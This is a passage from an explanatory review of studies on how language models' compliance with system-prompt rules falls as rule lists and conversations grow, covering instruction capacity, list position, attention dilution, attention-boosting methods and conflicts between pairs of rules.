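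This limit looks much harder than IFScale's mostly because of how it is scored. If a model follows each rule 95% of the time and failures are independent, it follows all 80 rules only 1.7% of the time (0.95⁸⁰). A model can therefore follow 19 rules out of 20 and still have a joint pass rate close to zero. The joint rate also doesn't show which rules fail. If Larkway went from 40 rules to 80, it would hardly notice the extra failures if they were spread thinly over minor rules, but it would notice at once if they all fell on the medical one.

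One of Eliav's checks suggests that multiplying the pass rates of individual rules doesn't fully explain the collapse by 80 rules. Eliav reports, without giving figures, that the collapse also appears when only the five fixed rules count. If five rules each had a pass rate of 80% and failed independently, the model would still follow all five about a third of the time. For the joint rate to approach zero, at least one of the five must be failing almost always. The word-count range is a likely candidate, because an essay that must include dozens of required words tends to run too long. If so, the added rules made the word-count rule harder to satisfy, and the model didn't necessarily forget anything.

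The layout of the list made no consistent difference across models. Eliav wrote the same rules as markdown (text with symbols marking headings and bullet points), plain text, prose and a table. The largest gap was at 80 rules, where Gemini 3.5 Flash obeyed 10.7 percentage points fewer rules in prose than in plain text, and 15 points fewer in a table. This happened because many of the affected replies contained no essay, only what looked like the end of the model's private check of the rules. The program marks such a reply as having broken nearly every requirement, although the model may have been working on the rules when it went wrong.

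### Rules that differ only in number

Both tests are open to Kutomanov's objection that adding rules also changes the task, even when the rules only require keywords. It is easier to write a coherent report that mentions "warehouse" than one that also mentions "actuary" and "lithium".

Kutomanov's own solution is to use text without meaning. The model receives a stream of random nouns, ten to a line, and a list of rules such as "lake -> stone", which means replacing every "lake" with "stone". It must copy the text, applying every rule and leaving all other words unchanged. Each noun has one syllable and is a single token for the model. No word appears in two rules, and the replacement words never occur in the original text, so applying one rule can't trigger or block another. The one correct answer is known in advance, and a program checks the model's output against it at every place where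 a rule applies.

These choices make the rules interchangeable. No rule is harder to understand than the rest, and obeying one takes no space away from another. If the model does worse with 60 rules than with six, it can't be because the extra 54 were harder or contradicted the first six. The task is unrealistic, though, since no operator asks for anything like this. Kutomanov gave it to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, in 2,958 requests with up to 256 rules, which produced 642,430 individual checks.

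The costs of load come out in logits. For a probability of success p,

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

where the fraction is the odds of success. A probability of 50% has a logit of 0, and 95%, which means odds of 19 to 1, has a logit of 2.94. Logits are convenient here because costs can be added together without the total ever passing 0% or 100%.

Rules 65 to 128 in a list did worse than the first rule by 1.05 logits, with a margin of error of 0.12. At that difference, a replacement with a 95% chance of being right near the top of the list would have an 87% chance in these later positions. The same drop in logits lowers 99% only to 97%, but 50% to 26%.

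Position made almost no difference among the first eight rules, which differed by no more than 0.04 logits. After that, the penalty for a later position grew by a factor of about 1.7 with each doubling of the rule's number. Separately, each doubling of the list's length lowered every rule by about 0.43 logits, regardless of position.

Kutomanov combines these losses into an "instruction capacity". For GPT-4o mini, it is 37 or 38 rules at a success level of 95%, and 44 to 46 at 50%. The calculation starts with the model's success at the lightest load, 18.8 logits, and subtracts the losses for all the rules in the list until the remainder reaches the chosen level. The 95% figure therefore doesn't mean that the model applies a rule correctly 95% of the time when the list has 37 rules. On the paper's fitted curves, the 37th rule in a list of 37 loses only about 2.8 logits, which leaves 16, so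 the model would almost never fail to apply it.

The lightest load is also a mathematical convenience. It combines a short text with rules that rarely apply, but a text would have to be long for 37 rules to each apply only rarely. The capacity may be useful for comparing models, but an operator shouldn't take it as a safe length for a system prompt.

How hard the rules were to follow seemed to depend on how often they applied as well as on how many there were. Given eight word-replacement rules, GPT-4o mini made about half of the replacements correctly when the text contained only eight different words and the rules covered all of them. It made practically all of the replacements correctly in a longer text with 64 different words, eight of which were covered by rules.

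### A follow-up with seven models

That last result had a different cause from the one it suggests. A model copying thousands of random words sometimes skips or repeats a passage. The original checker compared the answer with the correct text line by line, so after such a slip it could mark one replacement after another as wrong. Kutomanov (2026), in *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, instead matched answers to the correct text by content and separated three errors: losing the place, replacing a word wrongly, and applying a rule to a word that no rule covers.

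Most of the apparent competition between closely packed rules was trouble with copying. At most 16% of the failures in the original data were wrong replacements made in the right place. While GPT-4o mini kept its place in the text, it broke a rule in only 5% of cases. According to the fitted curves, making every word subject to a rule multiplied the model's odds of losing its place by about 160 million, but its odds of making a wrong replacement by only 5.6. In two Gemini models, wrong replacements became rarer with the same change.

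The follow-up gives capacities for seven models, now at the 50% level:

| Model | Instruction capacity (rules) | Reply length at which rule execution falls to 50% (words) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36.4 | 18,382* |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 34.3 | 842 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23.5 | 169,628* |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 18.8 | 4,524 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 17.0 | 39,459 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 14.6 | 932 |
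| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 10.0 | 197 |

*An asterisk marks a value beyond the measured range.*

GPT-4o mini's estimated limit at 50% success is 36.4 rules, about a fifth lower than the 44 to 46 in the earlier paper. The earlier paper's figure of 37 or 38 was for 95% success, so the 36.4 doesn't confirm it.

The fall is the net result of three changes. The new score ignores words that the model lost while copying, which should raise the capacity. The new data include the heaviest loads, which the earlier analysis left out and at which answers broke down. The new analysis also allows the spread in difficulty between requests to vary with load, instead of holding it constant. This increases the estimated drop from one rule to the longest lists from 2.1 logits to 3.4, which lowers the capacity. It is unclear how much each change contributed. Kutomanov dropped the 95% level because of the third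 change. When the spread varies with load, a capacity at 95% depends on which load the spread is taken from, but a capacity at 50% does not.

The table gives further reasons for caution. A small model from 2024 ranks first, and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning ranks last with a capacity of ten rules, although the number of rules hardly affected how well it applied them within the measured range. Its capacity again seems to be a sum of penalties, mostly for a late place in the list, rather than the point at which its rules start failing half the time. The models rank differently in the second column, where GPT-4.1 mini, third by number of rules, keeps following its rules longest as the reply grows. An operator with a long list and short replies might therefore reasonably choose a different model from an operator with a short list and long replies.

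### Are later rules lost first?

In long lists, models usually lose later rules first. All seven of Kutomanov's models followed rules less well further down the list, even with copying slips removed from the score. Those slips probably didn't create the effect in the original measurement either, because the words in the text were in random order. A model that lost its place would miss early and late rules alike, which would obscure any difference between them.

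IFScale supports the same conclusion. Jaroslawicz and colleagues divided the error rate in the last third of each list by the error rate in the first third. The ratio was close to 1 for the shortest lists, peaked at around 150 to 200 rules, and settled between 1 and 1.5 for most models beyond 300. They conclude that models favour the early rules under moderate load but fail about equally across the whole list when overloaded.

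The second half of that conclusion needs qualifying because a ratio of error rates has less room to grow as errors become common. If a model misses 2% of early words and 6% of late ones, the ratio is 3. If it misses half of the early words, the ratio can't exceed 2, even if it misses every late one. The gap in percentage points could widen while the ratio falls. Kutomanov's logits don't have this ceiling, and for GPT-4o mini they show the penalty still growing in the last group of rules (65 to 128).

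Position has little or no effect in short lists. Vasileva found a negligible effect in shuffled lists of up to 12 rules, which fits Kutomanov's nearly equal results for the first eight rules. However, effects in individual models could cancel out in the average if some models favour early rules and others favour late ones.

There is evidence that some models drop later requirements more often, while others drop earlier ones. According to Kutomanov's review, Li and colleagues asked models to write texts containing between three and 20 required words, and tested the same words in different orders. A word's place in the list affected how often every model included it. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B included the early words more often, while Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B included the late ones more often. These are old models, and stronger ones may make too few errors on 20 words for a preference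 to show.

The most informative comparison is between the two sizes of Llama 2, which share broadly the same design but leaned in opposite directions, one toward earlier rules and the other toward later ones. Jaroslawicz and colleagues suggest that the preference for early rules reflects a limitation of the architecture, since nearly all their models showed the same peak. Given the Llama 2 results, architecture may make some bias likely without determining its direction.

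A simple preference for recent text doesn't work as a general explanation either. Kutomanov's prompts put the rules before the text the model has to rewrite, so the last rule is closest to that text. If closeness determined how well rules were followed, GPT-4o mini should have followed the last ones best, but it followed them worst. Kutomanov guesses that each rule interferes with those after it, but the experiment measures only the shape of the decline and can't test this.

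The order of difficulty may matter too. Kutomanov's review also cites Zeng and colleagues, who rearranged the constraints within an instruction and found that models of several designs and sizes did better when the harder ones came first. If models follow early rules more reliably, the rules they drop most easily gain most from being placed early. Researchers who always list rules in the same order could then mistake an effect of position for an effect of rule type.

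To test the position of the whole list, Eliav placed the same block of rules either in the system prompt or at the start of the user's message, before the essay task. With 160 rules, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen 35B did better with the rules in the user's message (by 6.6 and 5.1 percentage points), while Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen 27B did worse (by 8.7 and 1.8). Claude Sonnet 5 showed no clear difference. Because the rules came before the task in both versions, distance can't have changed much. The main difference was whether the rules were presented as the operator's or the user's, and models evidently respond to that differently.

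### Why a number cannot rank the types

A limit on the number of rules a model can hold would explain why compliance with all types of rule falls as an operator adds more to a prompt, and why replies that obey every rule become so rare. In principle, it could also explain which types fail first, even if it lowered compliance with every rule by the same amount in logits. The same drop in logits takes more percentage points from a rule the model already follows less reliably. For example, a drop of 1.05 lowers compliance from 99% to about 97%, but from 70% to about 45%. Compliance would therefore fall fastest for the difficult rules.

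Vasileva's results allow a rough test of whether adding other rules weakens every rule equally. Compliance with the forbidden-word rule fell from 98% alone to 90% across all list lengths, a loss of about 1.7 logits. An equal loss would have left the exact sentence count, which models almost never got wrong by itself, above 95%, but it fell to 54%, a loss of more than five logits. The ban on a letter should have dropped from 47% to about 14%, but it didn't drop at all. The logits are inexact because they come from averages over 15 models, especially for the letter ban, on which the models differed widely. But the same models followed both the forbidden-word and sentence-count rules almost perfectly when each was given alone, and both rules appeared in lists of the same lengths and in shuffled order, yet the loss in logits was three times as large for the sentence count.

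The number of rules and their position can't explain that gap, so something about the requirements themselves must. This is harder to see in real system prompts because nobody shuffles the rules. If Larkway adds a rule after each complaint, its newest and most peculiar rules will end up at the bottom of the list. When the model breaks rule 90, the cause might be the rule's position or its content. Larkway could find out which by moving the rule to the top and running the same conversations again.

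## Does attention to the system prompt thin out as the text grows?

If Larkway's list grows from eight rules to 90, the model has more rules to follow and more text to read, and every customer message adds more text. According to the limited-attention explanation, this extra text draws attention away from the rules.

### How an attention head divides its total

Before a transformer produces its next token, each attention head computes a list of numbers called a query from the current token and compares it with a similar list, called a key, from every token so far. A closer match gives a higher score. For query q and the key kᵢ of token i, both d numbers long,

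sᵢ = q · kᵢ / √d

A function called softmax then converts the scores into attention weights:

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The weights are all positive and sum to one. The head then multiplies a third list from each token, its value vector, by that token's weight and adds up the results. The value vector holds the information a token contributes, and the weight sets how much it counts in the sum. Each layer has many heads, and each head computes its own queries, keys and values.

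Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. If a fourth token arrives with a score of 2, the weights become 40%, 15%, 5% and 40%. The original three have each lost about two fifths of their weight, although their scores haven't changed.

The same thing can happen to a rule. If all tokens have equal scores, a 20-token rule gets 20/n of the weight in a text of n tokens. If the rule's tokens instead score higher than all the others by an advantage A, its share is

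20eᴬ / (20eᴬ + n − 20)

| Length of text (tokens) | Share with equal scores | Share with an advantage of 3.0 | Advantage needed for a 4% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4% | 46% | 0 |
| 2,000 | 1% | 17% | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 3.9% | 3.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.02% | 0.4% | 5.3 |

If every token has the same attention score, the rule's share of attention falls from 4% to 0.2% as the text grows from 500 tokens to 10,000. Scoring the rule's tokens about 3.0 higher than the rest restores the 4%, so a model that has learned to pick out the rule can avoid this dilution. But that advantage has to grow by about 2.3 for each tenfold increase in the text to keep the share constant.

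### Drift within eight rounds of conversation

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that this happens in practice. The researchers wrote 100 system prompts, such as "Always reply in French", each with a test question and a program to score the answer. Two copies of the same chatbot then talked to each other for eight rounds under different system prompts. To test compliance at each round, they replaced the latest message to one of the chatbots with the test question for its system prompt.

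In tests on 200 pairs of prompts, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its instructions. GPT-3.5 Turbo did better, but its score still dropped by 10%.

To look for a cause, Li and colleagues measured how much of one head's attention went to the system prompt in 12 conversations with the smaller LLaMA2-7B. The share dropped sharply between the model's turns but stayed almost flat while the model wrote each answer. If the head had scored all tokens equally, the share would have fallen steadily with every new token, whoever wrote it, so the growing length of the text doesn't explain this pattern by itself.

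Li and colleagues say they have shown only that attention and compliance fall together. The evidence for a link is weaker still because they measured drift in the 70B chat model but attention in a single head of the 7B one. The chatbots also began to follow their partners' instructions. For example, a chatbot might become more joyful if its partner had been told to be joyful. Reduced attention to the system prompt could explain why a chatbot stops following its own instruction to speak French, but picking up its partner's joyfulness suggests that it is also imitating the conversation.

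In one side result, training on human feedback increased the share of attention that LLaMA2-7B gave to the system prompt, although the share still fell as the conversation went on. The increase supports the idea that models can learn to pick out rules.

Later work sometimes assumes that dilution happens. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rhea*, blame the model's wordy replies for weakening the effect of instructions. Their system compresses those replies and keeps lasting instructions at the front of the text. It raised accuracy by 1.04 points on a ten-point scale, but it also discards turns that seem irrelevant and retrains the model, so the improvement doesn't show how much harm dilution did.

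### How much of the prompt remains

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) measured how much difference a prompt still makes inside the model, rather than relying on attention weights. The title refers to the idea in physics that a black hole keeps almost no trace of what formed it.

Xiang takes two prompts, such as one mentioning rain in Paris and one mentioning snow, and follows each with the same human-written text. At each later token, Xiang compares the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent the text so far. Since the later text is identical, any difference must come from the prompts. The difference shrinks roughly in proportion to t^(−α), where t is the number of tokens since the prompt. Ten times as much text leaves a tenth of the difference if α is 1, as under plain dilution, and a quarter if α is 0.6.

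A model's weights limit how large its attention scores can be. If every score is between −B and B, a prompt of P tokens can get at most Pe²ᴮ/t of a head's attention t tokens later. That limit approaches zero as t grows, however large B is. Later tokens can also absorb information from the prompt and pass it on, which Xiang calls relay. Xiang proves that relay slows the fading only by logarithmic factors. In a model with L layers, the difference the prompt makes shrinks at least as fast as a constant times P(log t)^(L−1)/t once the text is long enough.

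But "long enough" here means far longer than any real conversation. In the first three layers of Pythia-160m, a small trained model, the gap between the highest and lowest scores was typically 17 or 18. With a gap that large, the bound is informative only if the text is tens of millions of times longer than the prompt. An advantage of 3.0, or even 5.3, is small by comparison, so the theorem doesn't rule out a model that keeps attending to its rules at full strength throughout a customer chat.

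Training made the prompt's influence fade faster. Beyond the first layers, the measured α was about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 in untrained models of the same design. In Pythia-160m the change began early, after roughly 0.3 to 1 billion tokens of training, when relay started to weaken.

These rates don't measure how fast chatbots lose their rules. The models tested had only learned to predict text, and most of the prompts were ordinary sentences. Knowing that it was raining in Paris does little to help a model continue an encyclopedia article, while an assistant's instructions matter for every reply. Xiang leaves open whether training a model to follow instructions changes the rate.

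Xiang tested whether dilution causes the fading by raising the attention scores of the prompt's tokens by an amount that grew with the logarithm of the text's length. If all tokens had equal scores, the full-strength boost would exactly cancel the dilution. As a control, Xiang gave a similar boost to an equally long passage just after the prompt. Both boosts raise perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text.

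| Boost | α in layer 6 | α in layer 11 | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.65 | – |
| Half strength, on the prompt | 0.31 | 0.48 | +2.6% |
| Half strength, on the control passage | 0.48 | 0.63 | +1.3% |
| Full strength, on the prompt | 0.11 | 0.25 | +16.1% |
| Full strength, on the control passage | 0.34 | 0.53 | +10.3% |

*Results for trained Pythia-160m. A lower α means slower fading.*

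Xiang concludes that dilution is necessary for the fading in these networks. The half-strength result in layer 11 supports this well, since boosting the prompt slowed the fading with little harm, while boosting the control passage barely slowed it. The full-strength result is harder to interpret because in layer 6, boosting the control passage had about half the effect of boosting the prompt. Xiang suggests that the control passage had already absorbed information from the prompt. This is plausible, but it means that the effect isn't confined to direct attention to the prompt.

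### Attention weight is a poor measure of influence

In these experiments, the attention weight on the prompt predicted how fast the prompt's influence would fade, but only during a short stretch of training. Earlier in training, the weights didn't reflect information that reached later tokens indirectly, through the tokens in between. Later in training, attention sinks dominated the weights. These are tokens, often including the first one in a text, that attract a lot of attention but carry little information.

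This weakens the evidence from LLaMA2, because Li and colleagues added up the attention on the whole system prompt, including its first token. A change in that total might come mostly from the attention sink rather than from attention to the instruction itself.

Value vectors also affect whether a model follows the system prompt. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied prompts in which the system and the user made conflicting demands, such as answering in English and in French. They found the attention heads in which the user's demand had more effect on the next token, then scaled the value vectors to strengthen the system's demand and weaken the user's. Compliance with the system prompt rose from 4.9% to 92.0% in one test of Llama 3.1 70B, although they had not directly changed the attention weights.

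A token's contribution is its attention weight multiplied by its value vector, so doubling either has the same effect. A rule with 4% of the attention can therefore outweigh text with 8% if its value vectors affect the output more strongly. However, the experiment also suppressed the user's request, so it doesn't show that the system's rule was too weak by itself.

### Raising attention to the rules

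If thin attention makes a model break rules, increasing the attention should help. Xiang gave Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct a system prompt to answer only in French and made it write 2,048 tokens. 31% of its outputs were entirely in French. A half-strength boost to the attention on the system prompt raised that share to 94%. A model three times larger improved from 84% to between 94% and 100%, depending on the boost.

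A constant boost of the same average size worked just as well in the larger model. Xiang takes this to mean that the benefit comes from extra attention in general, not from cancelling the effect of length. But the comparison doesn't separate these explanations well. For a 20-token prompt, the half-strength boost rises only from about 2.0 to 2.3 over the second half of the output, so a constant boost can have nearly the same effect there.

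As a side effect of the boosts, the larger model talked about the instruction in the second half of 56% to 69% of its outputs, up from 19%. Much of this was filler, because Xiang forced the model to keep writing after its story had ended. More natural conversations of eight turns avoided that problem but showed much smaller gains. Without a boost, 78% of 32 conversations stayed in French throughout, and the best boost raised this to 91%, a difference of four conversations.

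Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, treat the instruction and the rest of the text as competing for attention. Adding a bonus B to the instruction's scores multiplies its terms in the softmax by eᴮ. If an instruction has 10% of a head's attention, a bonus of 2.5 raises this to 58% and cuts everything else from 90% to 42%. In a simplified model of a transformer, they prove that the bonus makes the instruction harder for contrary text to override. But a large enough bonus also makes the model miss details that the answer needs, so Larkway's model might follow all eight rules but forget the customer's flight number.

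Guardieiro and colleagues mainly tested Llama 3 8B on 15 tasks, including adopting a persona and expressing a given emotion. Their constant bonus matched or outperformed the other methods they tried. The results show that more attention to a single instruction can help a model follow it, but they don't show what happens when many rules share a prompt.

Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, come closer to an operator's situation. Their method, SpotLight, measures the share of attention going to the instructions and raises it if it is below a target of 10%. They tested seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. On IFEval, whose prompts contain one to three rules, the average per-rule pass rate rose from 55% to 62% and the joint pass rate from 43% to 51%. On ManyIFEval, where each of their prompts had ten rules, they report that the joint pass rate improved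 by over 30%.

Larger models improved too. On IFEval, per-rule pass rates rose from 57% to 64% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 61% to 67% for Qwen2.5 72B. But these are still 2024 models, and the method requires access to a model's attention scores, which companies don't usually give to customers who use a model over the internet. Larkway therefore can't tell from these experiments whether a current commercial model has the same weakness.

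The IFEval results also leave the role of length uncertain. Its prompts are short, so a model that does better with extra attention may have been using the rules badly from the start. Venkateswaran and Contractor's test of five-turn conversations, each with five rules, is more relevant. Accuracy fell over the conversation by an average of 18.2% without SpotLight and 9.3% with it. Repeating the instructions at every turn reduced the fall from about 20% to about 5%.

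Both results fit dilution. If every token had the same attention score, repeating a 20-token rule every 500 tokens would keep the rule's share of attention at 4%. But repetition also puts the rule closer to the reply and makes it more prominent, so the SpotLight result is clearer evidence for dilution. It suggests lack of attention causes part of the decline in long conversations, at least in these models.

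### Thinner attention for every rule

None of this explains why a model would break one rule before another. For any two tokens, the ratio of their weights is

aᵢ / aⱼ = exp(sᵢ − sⱼ)

If the attention scores stay the same, the ratio of attention between two rules doesn't depend on the length of the text. If Larkway's ban on bullet points gets twice as much attention as its word limit in a short chat, it will still get twice as much in a long one, because dilution reduces both by the same factor.

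The explanation therefore needs another premise. Some rules may get higher attention scores than others. For example, when a customer mentions diabetes, the rule about medical conditions may match the query better than the rule about the closing sentence. Alternatively, some rules may need more attention than others to work.

Suppose that a rule's effect on the output is proportional to its share of attention, and that two rules in a 500-token text each have a 4% share, which gives each 4 units of effect. Rule A needs 3 units to change what the model would otherwise write, and rule B needs 0.5. If all tokens have equal attention scores, doubling the text to 1,000 tokens leaves each rule with 2 units, so A fails. B holds until the text passes 4,000 tokens. Attention thins equally for both rules, but A fails first because it needs a larger effect to change the output.

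Xiang's results suggest that fading is fairly even across types of change. In the last measured layer of trained Pythia-160m, α was 0.59 for a paraphrase, 0.65 for a change of language, 0.69 for a single changed word and 0.70 for two unrelated sentences. At those values, a tenfold increase in the text would leave between 20% and 26% of the difference. Xiang tested changes to sentences, not rules, but the figures show nothing like the large gap Vasileva found between rules on sentence counts and rules on forbidden words.

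Venkateswaran and Contractor offer some evidence that some rules gain more from attention than others. On ComplexBench, which combines different types of constraint, SpotLight helped most with structural constraints such as output formats, templates and punctuation. It also helped with topic, style and sentiment, but it helped little with lexical constraints and not at all with instructions to be helpful or supportive. If the rules that gain most from extra attention also lose most when attention declines, structural rules should fail before lexical ones, as Vasileva found.

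That inference isn't safe yet. A rule may gain little from extra attention because it already gets enough, or because the model can't follow it however much it gets. SpotLight also boosts the whole set of instructions and keeps their relative weights the same, so we can't use it to tell whether one rule failed because another had more attention. A better test would add irrelevant text to Larkway's prompt until one rule began to fail, then boost attention to that rule alone. If thin attention was the cause, compliance should recover, and it should recover less when the same boost goes to a neighbouring rule.

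Some rules may also depend less on attention to the system prompt because the model can continue a pattern already in its reply. When Xiang let models write freely, a simple classifier given a short passage 512 tokens in could still identify which of two languages the prompt had used, with 81% accuracy for Qwen2.5-0.5B. It could no longer detect a changed detail, a paraphrase or a change of genre. A model that has written several French sentences will probably write another, even if the original instruction has little influence by then. The same could be true of Larkway's rule on plain paragraphs, but not of the closing sentence, because nothing in the reply shows that the sentence is due.

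### A long prompt or a long answer?

A long prompt and a long answer both reduce the attention a rule gets, but at different points in the reply. If all tokens have equal attention scores, a 20-token rule in a 10,000-token prompt gets 0.2% of the attention when the reply begins and 0.19% after the model has written 300 tokens, so every rule is weak from the start. In a 300-token prompt, the rule's share starts at 6.7% and halves by the end of the same reply, so a rule that applies at the end gets less attention than one that applies at the beginning.

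Dilution by the model's own answer therefore fits the loss of end-of-answer rules better than dilution by a long prompt does, but the evidence that it happens is mixed. LLaMA2's attention to the system prompt stayed flat for stretches while the model was writing its own answers, which is evidence against it. Xiang's hidden-state results support it, and in a preliminary run the prompt's influence faded at about the same rate whether a person or the model had written the text. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because one study measured attention in a single head and the other measured influence on the hidden state.

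The models' outputs give less support to the idea that a growing answer dilutes attention to the rules. In Mittal's experiment, models also followed rules on capitals and JSON less often when the prompt included a maths problem, though those rules apply from the first word. Vasileva found that when models broke the ban on a letter, they usually did so near the start of a reply, where their own text had diluted the rule least. An advantage of only about 0.7 in attention score is also enough to offset a halving of attention.

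For Larkway, the length of the conversation probably matters more than the length of each reply. An 80-word reply is roughly 100 tokens, which would lower a 20-token rule's share of the context from 6.7% in a 300-token prompt to 5%. Twenty exchanges of 150 tokens each would lower it to 0.6%. But all eight rules would have lost attention before the next reply began, so dilution alone would not explain why the model would drop the closing sentence before the others.

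## Do rules interfere with one another, or fail separately?

Interference between rules could explain why one rule fails before its neighbour, which thinner attention can't explain. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether rules interfere. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, attribute failures to clashes between particular pairs of rules. Vasileva concludes that rules fail almost independently, and that models fail on long lists because each extra rule adds another chance to fail.

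### One format choice and four broken rules

Anand and Chattaraj wrote 22 rules that a program can check, covering format, length, wording, structure, reasoning and content. For each list length they tested, up to 20 rules, they drew 30 lists at random and attached each list to ten requests for advice. They kept contradictory combinations, arguing that nobody screens real prompts for contradictions either.

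| Model | 1 rule | 5 rules | 16 rules | 20 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4 | 82.7 | 62.1 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.9 | 82.3 | 53.5 | 43.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 96.4 | 84.5 | 25.9 | 20.0 |

*Per-rule pass rate, in per cent.*

In Anand and Chattaraj's main example, GPT-5-mini answered an eight-rule prompt with a 29-word JSON object. The reply followed four of the rules: it used JSON, stayed under 50 words, mentioned a year and included the word "therefore". It broke the other four, which asked for a title of at most ten words on the first line, a section headed "Assumptions", a final line beginning "Summary:", and lower-case letters throughout. The researchers say that choosing JSON made all four impossible to follow.

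Anand and Chattaraj's own list of impossible pairs supports only half of this. A reply that is a single JSON object can't include a separate summary line or a markdown heading. But JSON keys can be in lower case, and they class the title rule as compatible with JSON, presumably because an object can run over several lines. The lower-case rule did conflict with the summary line, which needs a capital S, but the model had already dropped the summary line. JSON therefore made two rules impossible to follow, and the model broke two more that it could still have followed.

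### Pairs that cannot both hold, and pairs that could

The 22 rules form 231 pairs, and Anand and Chattaraj class 15 of them as logically impossible. Nine involve JSON, three involve the lower-case rule and two involve a rule to wrap the whole reply in a code block. The last pair combines a maximum of 50 words with a minimum of 150. No model can obey both rules in any of these pairs, so failures on them don't measure a model's ability.

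For the other 216 pairs, they gave models just the two rules and compared the result with the single-rule pass rates:

interaction = P(A and B) − P(A) · P(B)

Here P(A) and P(B) are the single-rule pass rates, and P(A and B) is the share of replies that obey both rules when the prompt contains both. A negative value means that the pair does worse than two unrelated rules would. Some of Sonnet's results are striking:

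| Pair of rules | Expected (%) | Observed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| JSON; title of at most ten words | 100 | 0 |
| Exactly five bullet points; "Assumptions" section | 100 | 0 |
| Final "Summary:" line; line stating confidence | 95 | 0 |
| JSON; exactly three numbered citations | 90 | 10 |
| At most 50 words; "Reasoning" section | 100 | 40 |

Sonnet always followed the bullet rule and the assumptions rule when given either one alone, but never followed both when given them together, probably because it wrote five bullet points of advice and then listed its assumptions as bullet points too. Mittal's replies with three dog names and a bulleted calculation failed in the same way. A writer could follow both rules by numbering the assumptions or including them among the five bullet points.

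Anand and Chattaraj report that about 12% of the satisfiable pairs conflict, but their 95% confidence interval, 4.6% to 11.6%, doesn't contain that estimate, as it should. The 12% matches Sonnet's count of 26 pairs out of 216, which would give a standard interval of about 8% to 16%. The published interval would fit a count of 17 or 18, so it may come from a version of the analysis with a stricter significance test. Gemini had 34 conflicting pairs (15.7%) and GPT-5-mini had 23 (10.6%). Before the experiment, Anand and Chattaraj predicted at least 15%, which Sonnet reaches only if the impossible pairs are also counted.

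Rules can also help each other. Sonnet obeyed 42 pairs of rules together significantly more often than the single-rule rates predicted. About as many pairs (41) conflicted, including those that were impossible to obey together. The rule to name at least two sources benefited most, and Anand and Chattaraj attribute this to required sections giving the model somewhere to cite them.

Another attempt to measure conflict shows why the comparison with single-rule rates is essential. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) use the term "soft conflict" for two rules that are hard but not impossible to follow together, such as writing 300 words and never repeating one. They built ten-rule prompts from IFEval's rule types, removed outright contradictions, and had a model answer with each pair of rules separately. To get a conflict score, they added up how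 often the model broke at least one rule in each pair, then divided by the number of rules in the prompt. For Llama 3.3 70B, the score rose from 0.24 with two rules to 2.03 with ten, which they take as a sign that longer lists contain more inherent conflict.

But each rule is paired with one other rule in a list of two and with nine others in a list of ten. Dividing the scores by those numbers gives 0.24 and 0.23, so the average pair was no more troublesome in the longer lists. Two unrelated rules that each pass 88% of the time, which was Llama's rate with two rules, would also produce at least one failure in 23% of replies. The score therefore can't distinguish rules that conflict from rules that are hard. A more useful result is that the average score rose by 18% when Elder and colleagues stopped removing contradictions, which is equivalent to at least one failure in about 27% of replies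 instead of 23%.

### How much of the decline do clashes explain?

Some pairs of rules cannot both be followed, which limits how well any model can comply. Averaged over every possible five-rule list, Anand and Chattaraj's 15 impossible pairs would lower even a perfect model's compliance by about 8 percentage points. Compliance in their three models fell by 12 to 14 points between one rule and five, so these conflicts, rather than attention or memory, may explain more than half of the early decline.

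With 20 rules, a model can obey at most 80% to 90% of them, but only 12, or 60%, if it always answers in JSON. Sonnet's 60% is therefore about the best it could do while keeping to JSON. GPT-5-mini's 20% is far below either limit, although it had the fewest conflicting pairs of the three models. In a note on those counts, Anand and Chattaraj attribute its collapse to the accumulation of rules rather than to denser conflicts, which is hard to reconcile with their general claim that conflicts drive the decline.

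GPT-5-mini may instead have scored 20% because many of its replies were empty or cut off. An empty reply would pass four of the 22 rules, because it contains no "however", question marks or capital letters and is under 50 words. It would pass a fifth if the program accepts a blank title, for a score of 18% or 23%. Across the models, the three rules that held up best in long lists were the bans on "however", question marks and capitals. This doesn't prove that GPT-5-mini returned empty replies, but its score is close enough to an empty reply's that empty and cut-off replies should be counted before anyone theorizes about why the model failed.

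Rules on wording survived best, while rules on format and length declined most. The four rules that declined fastest required JSON, an opening "Answer:", a closing "Summary:" line and five bullet points. JSON is impossible to combine with nine other rules, and the opening and closing lines with three each. The bullet rule is impossible to combine with only one other rule, but it appears in two of Sonnet's ten strongest avoidable conflicts. The bans on "however" and question marks can be combined with every other rule. This is roughly the order we would expect if rules interfere with one another. The one clear exception is the lower-case rule, which held up well even though it is also impossible to combine with three others.

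Longer lists contain more conflicting rules. On average, an eight-rule list that includes the JSON rule contains three rules incompatible with it, and a 20-rule list contains eight. As a random list grows, a rule that can conflict with many others will therefore begin to fail much earlier than a rule that conflicts with none, even if both are equally easy for the model to follow.

### Failures that come together

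Vasileva approached the question from the other side, by asking whether two rules tend to fail in the same reply. For rules A and B, let a be the number of replies in which both fail, b the number in which only A fails, c the number in which only B fails and d the number in which both pass. The phi coefficient is

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

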